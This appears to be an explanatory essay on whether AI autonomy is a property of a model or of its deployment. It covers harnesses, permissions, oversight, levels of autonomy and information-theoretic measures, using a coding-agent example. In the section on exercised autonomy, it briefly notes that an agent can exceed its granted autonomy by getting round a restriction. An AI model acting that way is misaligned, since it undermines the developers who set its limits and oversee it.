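# Is autonomy a property of an AI model or of the way it is deployed?

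## One model, several deployments: what the question means

In artificial intelligence, autonomy is the degree to which a system works without human direction or oversight. It matters more in practice now that companies sell large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as agents. These systems run commands, edit files and carry on from one step to the next without waiting for a person. Customers, regulators and developers want to know how autonomous a given system is. But the same trained model can be used in very different products, and it is not obvious whether the question is about the model or the product.

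Suppose a developer's online shop has started to fail its automated tests, and she has a model that is good at programming. She can use the model to work on the fault in four ways.

- (a) In a chat window, without tools. She pastes in the error message and the code she suspects. The model proposes a change; she types it in, runs the tests and comes back if they still fail.
- (b) As an agent that needs approval for each command. The model can now ask to read files and run programs. Each time, a prompt appears on her screen, and nothing happens until she agrees.
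- (c) As an agent that runs without approval inside a sealed environment, here a copy of the project on a machine with no network connection. She starts it in the evening and reads the result in the morning.
- (d) As an agent with internet access and nobody watching. The machine holds the passwords for the live shop. The agent can download software and publish changes, and no one looks at what it does unless a customer complains.

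The same model does the work in all four.

### The parts of a deployment

The *model* is the trained network. Training determines a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, which are stored in a file that can be run on any number of machines and inside any number of products. If the owner publishes the file for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. A language model takes in text and returns more text, and it cannot open a file or run a test by itself.

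The *harness* is the software that turns the model's text into action. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, a control loop and rules for stopping. Many engineers also call it a scaffold, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes between the two terms. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, write the relation as agent = model + harness and state that "a raw model is not an agent".

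In deployment (b) the harness first assembles a text from the developer's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply contains, say, a request to run the tests. The harness extracts that request, asks the developer to approve it, runs the command if she agrees, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines this loop formally. A harness $h$ consists of three procedures, $(C_h, U_h, T_h)$. At step $t$ the task $x$ is in a state $s_t$, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The first procedure turns that state into a context, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$, which is everything the model sees at that step. The model $m$ answers with an action $a_t$, drawn from $\pi_m$, its distribution of possible responses to that context.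 $U_h$ then carries out the action, which yields an observation $o_t$ and the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The harness repeats this loop while $T_h(s_t) = 0$ and otherwise ends the run. The model appears only as $\pi_m$, unless the harness makes extra calls to it, for instance to summarise a long history. The definition has no term for a person, so a full description of (b) has to add the developer, who must approve the command in $a_t$ before $U_h$ runs it.

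*Permissions* are what the operator allows the agent to read, change or contact. *Oversight* is the means by which a person or another program can approve, watch, interrupt or undo what the agent does. Both usually take effect through code in the harness, and Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, counts approval gates and rollback among the harness's functions. It still helps to distinguish them from the harness, because a developer can often change either one in a settings file without changing the loop. It also helps to distinguish them from each other. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the human involvement a system requires and what the system can perceive and affect as independent design choices. It uses "autonomy" only for the first and calls the second "agency".

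Commercial coding agents already have separate controls of this kind. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the permission mode determines whether the agent asks before it acts, while a sandbox (a walled-off part of the machine) and other isolation limit what an action can reach once it runs. Permission modes, despite their name, therefore mostly set oversight. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, which is roughly (b). In auto mode a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and another mode skips nearly all checks.

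Codex, the equivalent product from OpenAI, also has two separate settings, an approval policy and a sandbox. OpenAI says that when the approval policy is "never", the agent does not stop for approval prompts. Combining that policy with a sandbox that confines edits to the project folder gives something close to (c). If the sandbox mode is "danger-full-access" instead and the developer also walks away, the result is close to (d). Network access is off in the default sandbox, but the user can turn it on with one line of configuration.

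Harness, permissions and oversight together, for one use of a model, make up a *deployment configuration*. For the four deployments of the shop's model the configurations look like this:

| Deployment | Harness | Permissions | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat window | Keeps the conversation; no tools | None beyond the text she pastes in | She reads and applies every change herself |
| (b) Approval for each command | Loop with file and command tools | The project on her own machine | She approves or refuses each command |
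| (c) Sealed environment | Same loop as (b) | A copy of the project; no network | None during the run; she can throw the copy away |
| (d) Open and unwatched | Same loop as (b) | The live shop, its passwords, the internet | None |

The step from (a) to (b) requires new software. From (b) to (d) the harness can stay exactly as it is.

### Three senses of autonomy

A ten-line script copies the shop's database to a backup disk every night. It has run for three years without human input, and it will fail on the first night that the disk has a new name. The agent in (b) could work out the new name, but it cannot run even the command that lists the disks until someone presses a key. Either one could defensibly be called more autonomous, because the word covers at least three quantities.

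*Capacity for autonomy* is how much a system could do successfully without help. *Granted autonomy* is how much it may do without asking. The agent in (b) has a high capacity for autonomy but is granted little, while the script has a low capacity but is granted a lot. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases a scheme for corporate use on this difference. It compares an agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job alone but must still ask for approval first. It also says that a less capable system may receive more freedom than a capable one if its scope is narrow enough. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives an example much like the script: an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running unsupervised in the background through a large volume of sums.

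*Exercised autonomy* is how much the system actually does without human involvement. It can be less than the autonomy granted. Suppose that in (c) the developer leaves the agent to work overnight, but it stops after six minutes to ask which of two payment libraries she prefers. It has exercised only six minutes of the night she granted it. Exercised autonomy can also exceed the grant, when an agent gets round a restriction. In some cases it is unclear how much autonomy has been exercised. In (b), a developer who has approved forty commands may approve the next without reading it; Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) mentions that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. The grant has not changed, but whether exercised autonomy has increased depends on whether approving a command unread still counts as involvement.

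The term "capacity" is also ambiguous. The chat window in (a), judged as a complete system, has very little capacity because it cannot run a single test. People who still say the model has high capacity mean that it could do a lot inside a suitable harness. This usage is reasonable, but it assumes an imagined harness while sounding as if it were about the weights alone.

### The model view, the deployment view and the pair

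According to the *model view*, autonomy can be scored on the model. Deployments (a) and (d) use the same model without retraining, and a competent programmer can switch between them in an afternoon. But she cannot configure the ability to plan a repair, notice two hours in that it has failed and try something else. If the model did not learn this in training, removing the approval prompts will only produce a longer series of mistakes. Training also shapes habits, such as stopping to ask when a request is unclear, and the model carries these into every deployment. On this view, permissions and oversight restrain the model's autonomy but do not reduce it. Anthropic accepts the premise, if not the whole conclusion, when it calls the model the place "where core capabilities come from". Current practice also supports the view. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds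 that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that safety frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind set risk thresholds by whether a system can complete certain multi-step tasks by itself.

The *deployment view* holds that autonomy can be scored only on a deployment configuration with a model in it. Autonomy means acting without somebody's involvement, and a file of numbers neither acts nor involves anybody. Whether the developer must approve a command is a fact about (b) that inspecting the weights would not reveal. A score for the weights would also be of little use to her, because it would be the same for (a) and (d), and she wants to know how those two differ. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and treat autonomy as a decision that developers can make separately, even when the agent's capabilities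 and surroundings stay fixed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) applies this idea by rating agent applications from their code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says in a footnote that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" but emerges from a deployment. The same footnote lists the model's own behaviour among the things that shape autonomy, which leans towards a third position.

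That third position is that autonomy belongs to the pair of model and deployment, and that neither has an autonomy score of its own. Wang and colleagues define an agent as the pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness, Liu holds that agentic capability is best understood at the level of that pair, and Anthropic tells engineers that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. These statements are about performance, but the same reasoning applies to independence. An approval rule determines when the agent must ask, but not how often it will attempt something that triggers the rule or stop when no rule requires it to. A model that checks in readily under a loose rule may interrupt the developer as much as a model that never checks in voluntarily under a strict rule, so knowing only the rule or only the model is not enough to predict the number of interruptions. Anthropic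 also includes the user, since users change how they supervise as they gain experience. The deployment side of the pair therefore has to be the whole configuration, including the human overseer, and not just the harness.

Some of this disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Defenders of the model view usually mean the model's capacity, while defenders of the deployment view usually mean the permission the system is given. But they also disagree about what should happen when someone swaps a part. If the model view is right, a model's autonomy score should hold when it moves from one competent harness to another. On a strict reading of the deployment view, replacing the model in (b) with a better one while keeping the approval rule would make the agent more skilful but no more autonomous. Those who attribute autonomy to the model and deployment together expect the score to change with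 either swap, and they expect the effect of a new harness to depend on the model inside it.

The choice matters because a rating attached to a model's weights applies to every copy of them, including copies in configurations the rater never saw. For the same reason, the choice bears on whether weights can be dangerous in themselves. A rating attached to a deployment lapses when somebody changes a setting. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, for example, would need renewal after a change to an agent's tools or environment. A routine software update can also change a setting and expand what an agent is permitted to do, even if its owner never chose a mode. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default, whereas older versions started in Manual.

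## Autonomy as a relation between a machine, a task and a supervisor

The disagreement between the model view and the deployment view predates language models. Roboticists and military engineers had a version of it over drones and planetary rovers, and some came to believe that autonomy is always independence from someone in some task, rather than a property of the machine itself.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi generalized this idea in his work on software agents in the 1990s. He treated autonomy as a three-place relation in which *x* is autonomous from *y* with respect to *z*. The agent is *x*, while *y* may be a person, another program or the physical surroundings, and *z* may be a goal, an action or a resource. The coding agent in deployment (b) of the online shop, which needs approval for each command, is autonomous from the developer in choosing which command to propose,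 but not in running it. In (d), with internet access and nobody watching, it is autonomous from her in both choosing and running commands. It may still depend on a company that hosts the model and can cut off access. If the weights are open and she runs them on her own machine, that dependence disappears, even though the weights are the same.

*Autonomy* (2020), a University of Queensland guide for people who debate the law on such machines, concludes that nobody can define an autonomous system by its technical features alone, because autonomy depends on what the human does. In its aircraft example, a simple autopilot holds course and altitude, and a better one also plots the route and lands the plane, but people still refuel the plane. The aircraft as a whole does not become autonomous at any particular point. As shorthand, people can agree on a list of critical functions and call a plane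 autonomous if it performs them all.

The guide also describes two ways to measure the degree of autonomy in a single function, by how often the machine needs a person and by how detailed the person's instructions have to be. The two measures can rank the same machines differently. A coding agent that asks forty yes-or-no questions needs a person more often than one that asks for help once, but the second agent may need more detailed instructions, such as exactly which lines to change.

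Some philosophers start from inside the agent instead. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, understands a machine's autonomy as control over itself. He builds on Margaret Boden, who asks how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms organised themselves, and whether the agent can reflect on them and change them. How well a machine meets these criteria still depends partly on its harness. The weights of a typical deployed model do not change while it works, so what the shop's agent finds out on Tuesday is available on Wednesday only if the harness has saved it.

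Wheeler needs the demanding notion of autonomy because he wants to know what a superintelligence with its own goals would have to be like. He distinguishes it from a milder notion, in which people hand some control over to a car or a weapon. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. Customers who ask about a coding agent's autonomy usually want to know how much control they are handing over and how much autonomy the agent has in means, and the relational account is strongest for these kinds of autonomy.

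### Military robotics and the case against levels

The best-known statement of the relational claim in engineering is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's task force looked for obstacles to the use of autonomous functions in drones and other unmanned vehicles. It found that some military leaders misunderstood autonomy, imagining computers that make independent decisions and take uncontrolled action. The task force wanted designers to stop treating autonomy as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation" and to think about how the human and the system work together.

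The task force also recommended that the Department of Defense stop using "levels of autonomy", which engineers had taken from popular versions of Thomas Sheridan's early work for NASA. Sheridan wanted to describe how a human and a machine were interacting at a given time in a mission, but the armed services treated his levels as stages for vehicles to advance through. The task force objected that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and that each can divide the work between human and computer differently. For example, a drone might hold its course unaided while a pilot on the ground picks the next target. These two functions are at different levels, so a single level for the whole vehicle would be wrong about one of them.

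Some of the report fits this position less well. The task force maintained that humans supervise all autonomous systems at some level, but in a deployment like (d) that is true only in the weak sense that people set the limits beforehand. It also advised the services to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, so that they could upgrade the software without building new vehicles. Software that can be bought and upgraded by itself looks a lot like the "widget or discrete component" that the task force said autonomy is not. The two positions are compatible if the software carries a capacity and autonomy arises only when people put it to use, but the task force called both "autonomy".

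In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), an essay prompted by the board's report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues supply the missing distinction by dividing autonomy into *self-sufficiency*, an entity's ability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. Neither guarantees the other. The early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Failure would have been so costly that a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, which they call over-trust, is to give a machine a lot of freedom that it cannot cope with. Self-sufficiency corresponds closely to capacity for autonomy, and self-directedness to granted autonomy. Their scheme has no separate name for exercised autonomy.

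Bradshaw and colleagues give seven reasons against levels of autonomy. Several concern design. For instance, levels do not explain how to build good teamwork between people and machines, or how to turn a design into software. Other reasons bear on whether a machine can have a level at all. They argue that levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent, and that levels do not form a consistent order, since a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time. They also argue that autonomy is relative to the context of the activity, and describe it as "an idealized characterization of observed or anticipated interactions" between the machine, the work and the situation.

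Bradshaw and colleagues hold that self-sufficiency, like self-directedness, depends on circumstances, which goes further than distinguishing the two. A home thermostat works well by itself in a living room but would not do so outdoors in Antarctica. They add that in most cases machines can handle only a fixed set of tasks and goals. That was fair in 2013 but is much less so for language models, which take on tasks that nobody listed beforehand. The thermostat argument does not depend on that claim. But it leaves a question open, because the range of temperatures in which a thermostat works seems to be a property of the thermostat itself.

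### What a driving level is a level of

The car industry still uses levels of automation, and several frameworks for AI agents have borrowed them. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, which defines six, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). Under the standard, a level applies to whichever driving features are engaged at the time, although people often speak of "a Level 4 car". A car can have several features at different levels, so the level in use can change during a trip.

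The technically equivalent international edition, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), ties each feature to a level and, where one applies, to an *operational design domain*, the conditions the feature was designed for. One of its examples is a Level 3 feature that drives in heavy traffic on freeways but relies on a person to take over when something goes wrong. Another is a Level 4 feature that drives within a marked-off urban centre and handles such failures itself, but its Level 4 rating does not cover country roads. A set of SAE International slides, hosted by the US road-safety regulator, instead applies levels to all the functions that a driver can engage together, regardless of domain, but the text of the standard is the better authority.

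SAE International also defines levels by the roles that the design gives to the driver and the system, whether or not they perform those roles. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control and ignores the road is still the driver. By the same rule, a developer who approves commands without reading them is still the approver, and the agent's level stays the same. Driving levels therefore measure granted autonomy and would not reflect a rise in exercised autonomy caused by inattention. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because the car acts on its own only for a moment and the driver's role does not change. The standard lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms.

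### Which kind of autonomy a model has by itself

Someone who thinks autonomy is a property of the model could accept all this and still want to score the weights for autonomy. "Taller than" is also a relation, but it holds because each person has her own height. "Autonomous from" might likewise depend on a property that each model has by itself. The philosophy of dispositions offers a way to test this.

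A disposition is a property that shows itself only in certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model may be able to repair a program even if nobody ever gives it one. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if perfect duplicates must share it whatever their surroundings. Many of them had assumed that all dispositions are intrinsic, but Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are not. Her example is a key with the power to open a particular door. If somebody changes the lock, the key loses that power, though its metal is unchanged. The key still has the power to open any lock of a certain shape, but this does not refute McKitrick, because that power is a separate, intrinsic disposition, while the power to open the particular door is extrinsic.

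Capacity for autonomy divides in the same way. "Able to repair this shop overnight" is like the power to open that door, because the model can lose it without any retraining if the shop's owner removes a tool. The counterpart of "opens locks of this shape" is the probability $p(m,h,x)$ that model $m$ completes a specified task $x$ in a specified harness $h$ when no person helps. Two copies of the same weights must have the same $p$ if the harness and the task are the same, including the tools, the files and the settings for choosing among possible replies. Capacity defined this way is intrinsic to the model, so the model view is correct here.

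But the model has one such probability for every combination of harness and task, so reducing them to a single score requires a choice. Taking the best result over all harnesses would give every model a score close to 1, because a harness is a program, and for any given task somebody could write one that already contains the finished repair. To avoid this, we would have to restrict the comparison to reasonable harnesses, and the model's weights do not determine which harnesses are reasonable.

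Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities, from the debate about free will, raises a related difficulty. Someone has the narrow ability to do something if she has the necessary skill and the physical and mental makeup to use it, and the wide ability if she also has the means and the opportunity. A good swimmer in a desert has only the narrow ability to swim. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue similarly that a brain's capacity for agency is not reduced when the body cannot carry out its intentions. This reasoning seems to apply to the model in the chat window of deployment (a), which can work out a repair but has no means of running a test.

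Whether a bare model has the narrow ability to act autonomously depends on whether its harness is more like a swimmer's water or a swimmer's arms. Without water, a swimmer lacks only the opportunity to swim, but without arms, she lacks even the narrow ability. Harnesses provide some opportunity and some ability. A tool that runs a test when asked mostly gives the model access to the world, while a memory that keeps a long plan in order, or a loop that makes the model check its work, supplies part of the competence. Vihvelin's distinction does not settle where the agent ends, because that question rarely arises with people.

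The other two senses of autonomy, granted and exercised, are both extrinsic to the model. Granted autonomy depends on permissions, and two copies of the same model file can run under opposite permissions at the same time. Exercised autonomy depends on what happens in a particular run. Only the model's trained tendency to stop and ask in a given context is intrinsic, and it is just one of the things that determine how a run goes.

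### Agency and the choice of a frame

The doubt about where the agent ends is one case of a more general problem. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can measure a system's agency, meaning its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, without first making certain choices, which together it calls a reference frame. The paper builds on an account by the cognitive scientist Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which it presents as four conditions, and tries to show that each depends on such a choice.

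An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person depending on the activity. Similarly, an observer can draw the boundary of a learning program around the entire neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Important quantities, such as the program's optimal policy, can change with the boundary. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. One formal method for finding the source starts from a causal model, and whether it finds an agent depends on which variables the modeler included.

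The third condition is having a goal, but every system with outputs behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can seem to have 20 degrees as its goal. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, for instance that attributing a goal must help explain the system. The last condition is adaptivity. A program with a fixed response to each situation is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its response to a given situation has to change.

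Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and do not give a mathematical definition of a frame or a proof. They also consider that the boundary condition may be different in kind from the others, because drawing a new boundary picks out a different agent. They answer that their case does not rest on that condition alone. For deployed models, though, the boundary condition matters most in practice, because it determines whether a question about autonomy is about the weights or the product.

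Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so no longer an objective feature of anything. A comparison with speed answers part of this objection. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but anyone can measure either, and people who agree on the frame of reference will agree on the speed. Similarly, once the boundary is drawn around the model and its harness, it is an objective question whether that system can publish a change without the developer.

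The comparison with speed is limited because physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it. If it is arbitrary which goals count as meaningful, then Kagan and colleagues have a point. But at least the choice of boundary need not be arbitrary, because it can depend on why someone is asking. Someone buying a coding agent has reason to draw the boundary around the product, while someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights has reason to draw it around the weights.

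The alternative proposed by Kagan and colleagues probably needs a frame too. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of past activity. Only Class III systems meet their necessary condition for agency. A language model with frozen weights applies a fixed rule to its input. But if we draw the system's boundary to include a file of instructions that the model rewrites as it works, the system's rule changes with its own activity, which looks like Class III. Even a thermostat is hard to place, because they give "classical on/off thermostats" as an example of Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" as an example of Class II, although bang-bang control is an engineering term for switching on and off.

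### Measuring autonomy with information theory

A measure of autonomy from research on artificial life shows how much can depend on the boundary. Bertschinger and colleagues, in *Autonomy* (2008), start from a system and its environment and ask how much of the system's next state comes from the system itself. They use mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $Y$ reveals about $X$. Let $S_n$ be the state of the system at step $n$ and $E_n$ the state of the environment. In the one-step notation of *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), the first measure is

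$$A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n) = H(S_{n+1} \mid E_n) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, E_n).$$

The bar means "given", and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. The original version conditions on the environment's whole history. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains the first term on the right as *non-heteronomy*, meaning that the environment does not fully determine what the system does next. Non-heteronomy alone is not enough for autonomy. A device that tosses a coin at every step is unpredictable from outside, but knowing its present state does not help predict the next one either, so the two terms are equal and $A$ is zero. A high score requires that the environment leave the system's next state uncertain and that the system's present state remove much of that uncertainty.

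Bertschinger and colleagues report that this measure works well if the system cannot affect its environment and the two do not act in combination. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving the environment out and using $A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n)$. Most agents fall between these cases. For example, by midnight the agent in the sealed environment of deployment (c) is mainly reading files it has changed. The first measure attributes to the files whatever they predict about the agent's next step, even where the agent wrote them. The second attributes to the agent everything that its own past predicts, including what the failing tests forced on it. A causal version of the measure can resolve this if it is known how the system and environment affect each other. That is often realistic for a software agent, because people can read the harness code.

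Joint action remains a problem even then. Suppose the system's bit and the environment's bit are both fair coin tosses, and the next state is 1 exactly when they differ. Knowing only one of the bits doesn't help predict the next state, but the two together determine it. So $A^* = 0$ and $A = 1$, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between the system and the environment. An approval prompt is somewhat similar, because a command runs only if the agent proposes it and the developer agrees.

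The measure's inventors did not have language models in mind, but it can be applied to them. If the system's boundary encloses only the weights, $S_n$ is constant throughout a run and has no entropy, so $A$ and $A^*$ are both exactly zero for every model, however capable. If the boundary also includes the conversation record and the agent's notes, the score can rise above zero. This does not prove the deployment view, because the measure gives higher scores to systems whose state carries over from one step to the next, and frozen weights carry over nothing they did not already contain. *Autonomy*, a short summary of the work (Bertschinger, 2009), mentions a close relationship between autonomy and memory. In a language-model agent, the harness usually keeps the memory.

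One could try to use data to find the boundary between a system and its environment. *Hybrid Life* (2022), a survey of research on living and artificial systems, describes proposals that look for the system whose past best predicts its own future, with or without discounting what the environment already reveals about that future. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) points out that methods based on correlations over time do not separate the system's contribution from the environment's, which is necessary for finding the boundary.

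### A worked example with one bit

The following example is an illustration, not Bertschinger and colleagues' measure. A model proposes an action $M$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A supervisor usually lets the proposal through, but with probability $q$ discards it and substitutes the result of a separate fair coin toss. Let $X$ be the action the system carries out. How much does $X$ reveal about $M$?

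The substituted bit agrees with the proposal half the time by chance, so $X$ differs from $M$ with probability $q/2$. Since $X$ is itself equally likely to be 0 or 1, it has one bit of entropy. The uncertainty that remains about $X$ when one knows $M$ is $h_2(q/2)$, where $h_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy function. Therefore

$$I(X;M) = 1 - h_2(q/2).$$

An observer who also has a log of the substitutions can learn more about the proposal. When there was no substitution, the action is the same as the proposal, and otherwise it gives no information about the proposal. The observer therefore learns $1-q$ bits on average.

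| Chance of substitution, $q$ | Bits about the proposal, from the action alone | Bits about the proposal, from action and log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, and its proposals always have one bit of entropy. A defender of the model view can say that this quantity belongs to the model. The supervisor determines how much those proposals affect the actions taken. When the supervisor replaces only one action in ten, the figure still falls from 1 to 0.71, because an observer without the log cannot tell which actions the supervisor replaced, so every action becomes slightly less reliable evidence of what the model proposed. The measure also gives every action equal weight. A supervisor who stepped in only when the agent tried to delete the shop's customer records would barely change the figure, though most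 owners would consider that the most valuable form of supervision.

If the supervisor is a program instead of a person, none of the numbers change, because the calculation didn't require a human, and the model is exactly as restricted as before. But if we draw the boundary around the model and the supervising program together, everything that determines $X$ happens inside it, and no person's choice during the run affects $X$. During the run, the combined system is therefore fully independent of people at every value of $q$, even at $q = 1$, where the model has no influence at all. The system still depends on human design, because somebody wrote the supervising program and chose $q$.

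In Castelfranchi's terms, *x* has changed from the model to the pair, and *y* from the supervisor to people in general. At $q = 1$, the model has no autonomy from its supervisor, but the system has complete autonomy from people while it runs. Real products can work this way when a second program approves an agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If a company replaces its human approvers with such a program and has it apply the same rules, the system becomes more independent of people, but the model gains no freedom.

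## Autonomy as a design decision: frameworks that score it apart from capability

Several frameworks treat autonomy as a decision about whether a person, a program or nobody approves what an agent does. They score autonomy separately from capability, so a developer can raise or lower a system's autonomy without changing its capability. In most of these frameworks, though, autonomy still depends partly on the model.

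*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, presented an early framework for scoring autonomy separately from capability. Its main aim was to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. It grades systems by the breadth of their abilities and by how well they perform compared with people. An Emerging system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, a Competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, and an Exceptional one reaches the 99th percentile. These grades depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

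Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a second scale, whose six levels describe how people and the system work together. Level 0 involves no AI. At Levels 1 through 4 the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. They hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels but does not determine which one people use. They expect an Emerging general system to be good enough to serve as a consultant, which does substantial work but only when someone calls on it, and they expect full autonomy to require an Exceptional system. Designers can still choose any lower level. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want a car with no automation to teach a learner, hold a driving test or drive for fun. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and decide not to deploy it autonomously.

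The two scales are partly linked. Level 5 assumes an AI that acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. A designer cannot produce this behavior just by choosing Level 5, because it depends on the model. Morris and colleagues include the ability to judge when to ask for help among those that a test for AGI should cover. Capability also depends partly on deployment. They grade DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert in theory, but suggest that it may be only Competent in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best work.

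Their expectations about full autonomy are also out of date. In 2023 they listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Developers now leave coding agents to run overnight, as in deployment (c) of the online shop, without first checking that the model outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues allowed that a general system with uneven abilities might reach higher autonomy in the tasks it does best, which may explain part of this. But they call a way of working "unlocked" when it is likely to succeed, and people can adopt it before then. Checking a model against the 99% threshold would be hard anyway, since they did not propose a benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which calls their levels a first step, finds that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

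### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as entirely a design decision, defining it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another AI agent, and involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. A program that approves an agent's actions, like those in the previous section, is not the user because it did not make the request. A developer who hands her approvals over to such a program therefore raises the agent's autonomy.

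They distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools can extend or limit its agency. The unsupervised calculator agent from the first section has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Feng and colleagues follow one imaginary agent through five levels of autonomy to show that a developer can vary autonomy without changing capability. The agent's model is about as capable as the one behind OpenAI's computer-using agent. The agent can browse the web, operate graphical interfaces, run code and write documents. It shares an ordinary computer with a user, who asks it how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

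- Level 1, the user as operator. She plans the research and does most of it herself. When she opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a report if she clicks a button, and later completes lines of code as she plots the data. It takes no action that she has not requested or approved.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She gives it the reading and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When it meets a paywall it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. She can take over any of its work at any time.
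- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and carries out the research, but asks her which areas deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it, comment and request changes, but she cannot take control.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent shows her its plan without waiting for comments. It chooses the datasets and ignores articles it cannot open. It contacts her only when it needs something such as a password, or her approval for a consequential step.
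- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent produces the complete report, with code and figures, and works around every obstacle by itself. She can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to intervene.

The levels differ in how much of a decision the user makes, as well as how often she makes one. At Level 3, the agent may ask her what she wants from the final report, while at Level 4 it proposes a bulleted document and asks her to confirm.

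Because the scale combines these two things, some real deployments are hard to place on it. In deployment (b) of the online shop, the developer approves or refuses each command. This resembles the approver's role in Level 4, but a Level 4 agent asks only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues say elsewhere that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which suggests Level 1. Deployments (c) and (d) are both at or near Level 5 because nobody is involved in either, although one agent works on a sealed copy and the other has the live shop's passwords. On this scheme they differ in agency and environment, not in autonomy. That is consistent, but the shop's owner cannot judge her risk from the level alone.

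### The argument from a fixed model

The example supports an argument against the model view:

1. With the model, the tools and the environment fixed, a developer can still choose the level of autonomy.
2. What varies while the model is fixed is not fixed by the model.
3. So autonomy is not a property of the model alone.

Feng and colleagues assert that agents with the same model can have different levels of autonomy if they are designed differently. Let $L(m,d)$ be the level of an agent with model $m$ and design $d$. If $L(m,d_1) \neq L(m,d_2)$ for some model and two designs, then $L$ cannot be a function of $m$ alone. One real case is enough to show this, so it does not matter that the research agent is imaginary. Claude Code and Codex users create many such cases whenever they change the approval setting and keep the model.

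The argument does not show that the model is irrelevant to autonomy. Changing a rectangle's height while keeping its width changes the area, so area does not depend on width alone, but it still depends on width. To show that the model makes no difference, one would have to keep the design fixed, try many models and find that the level of autonomy never changed. The research example cannot show this because it has only one model.

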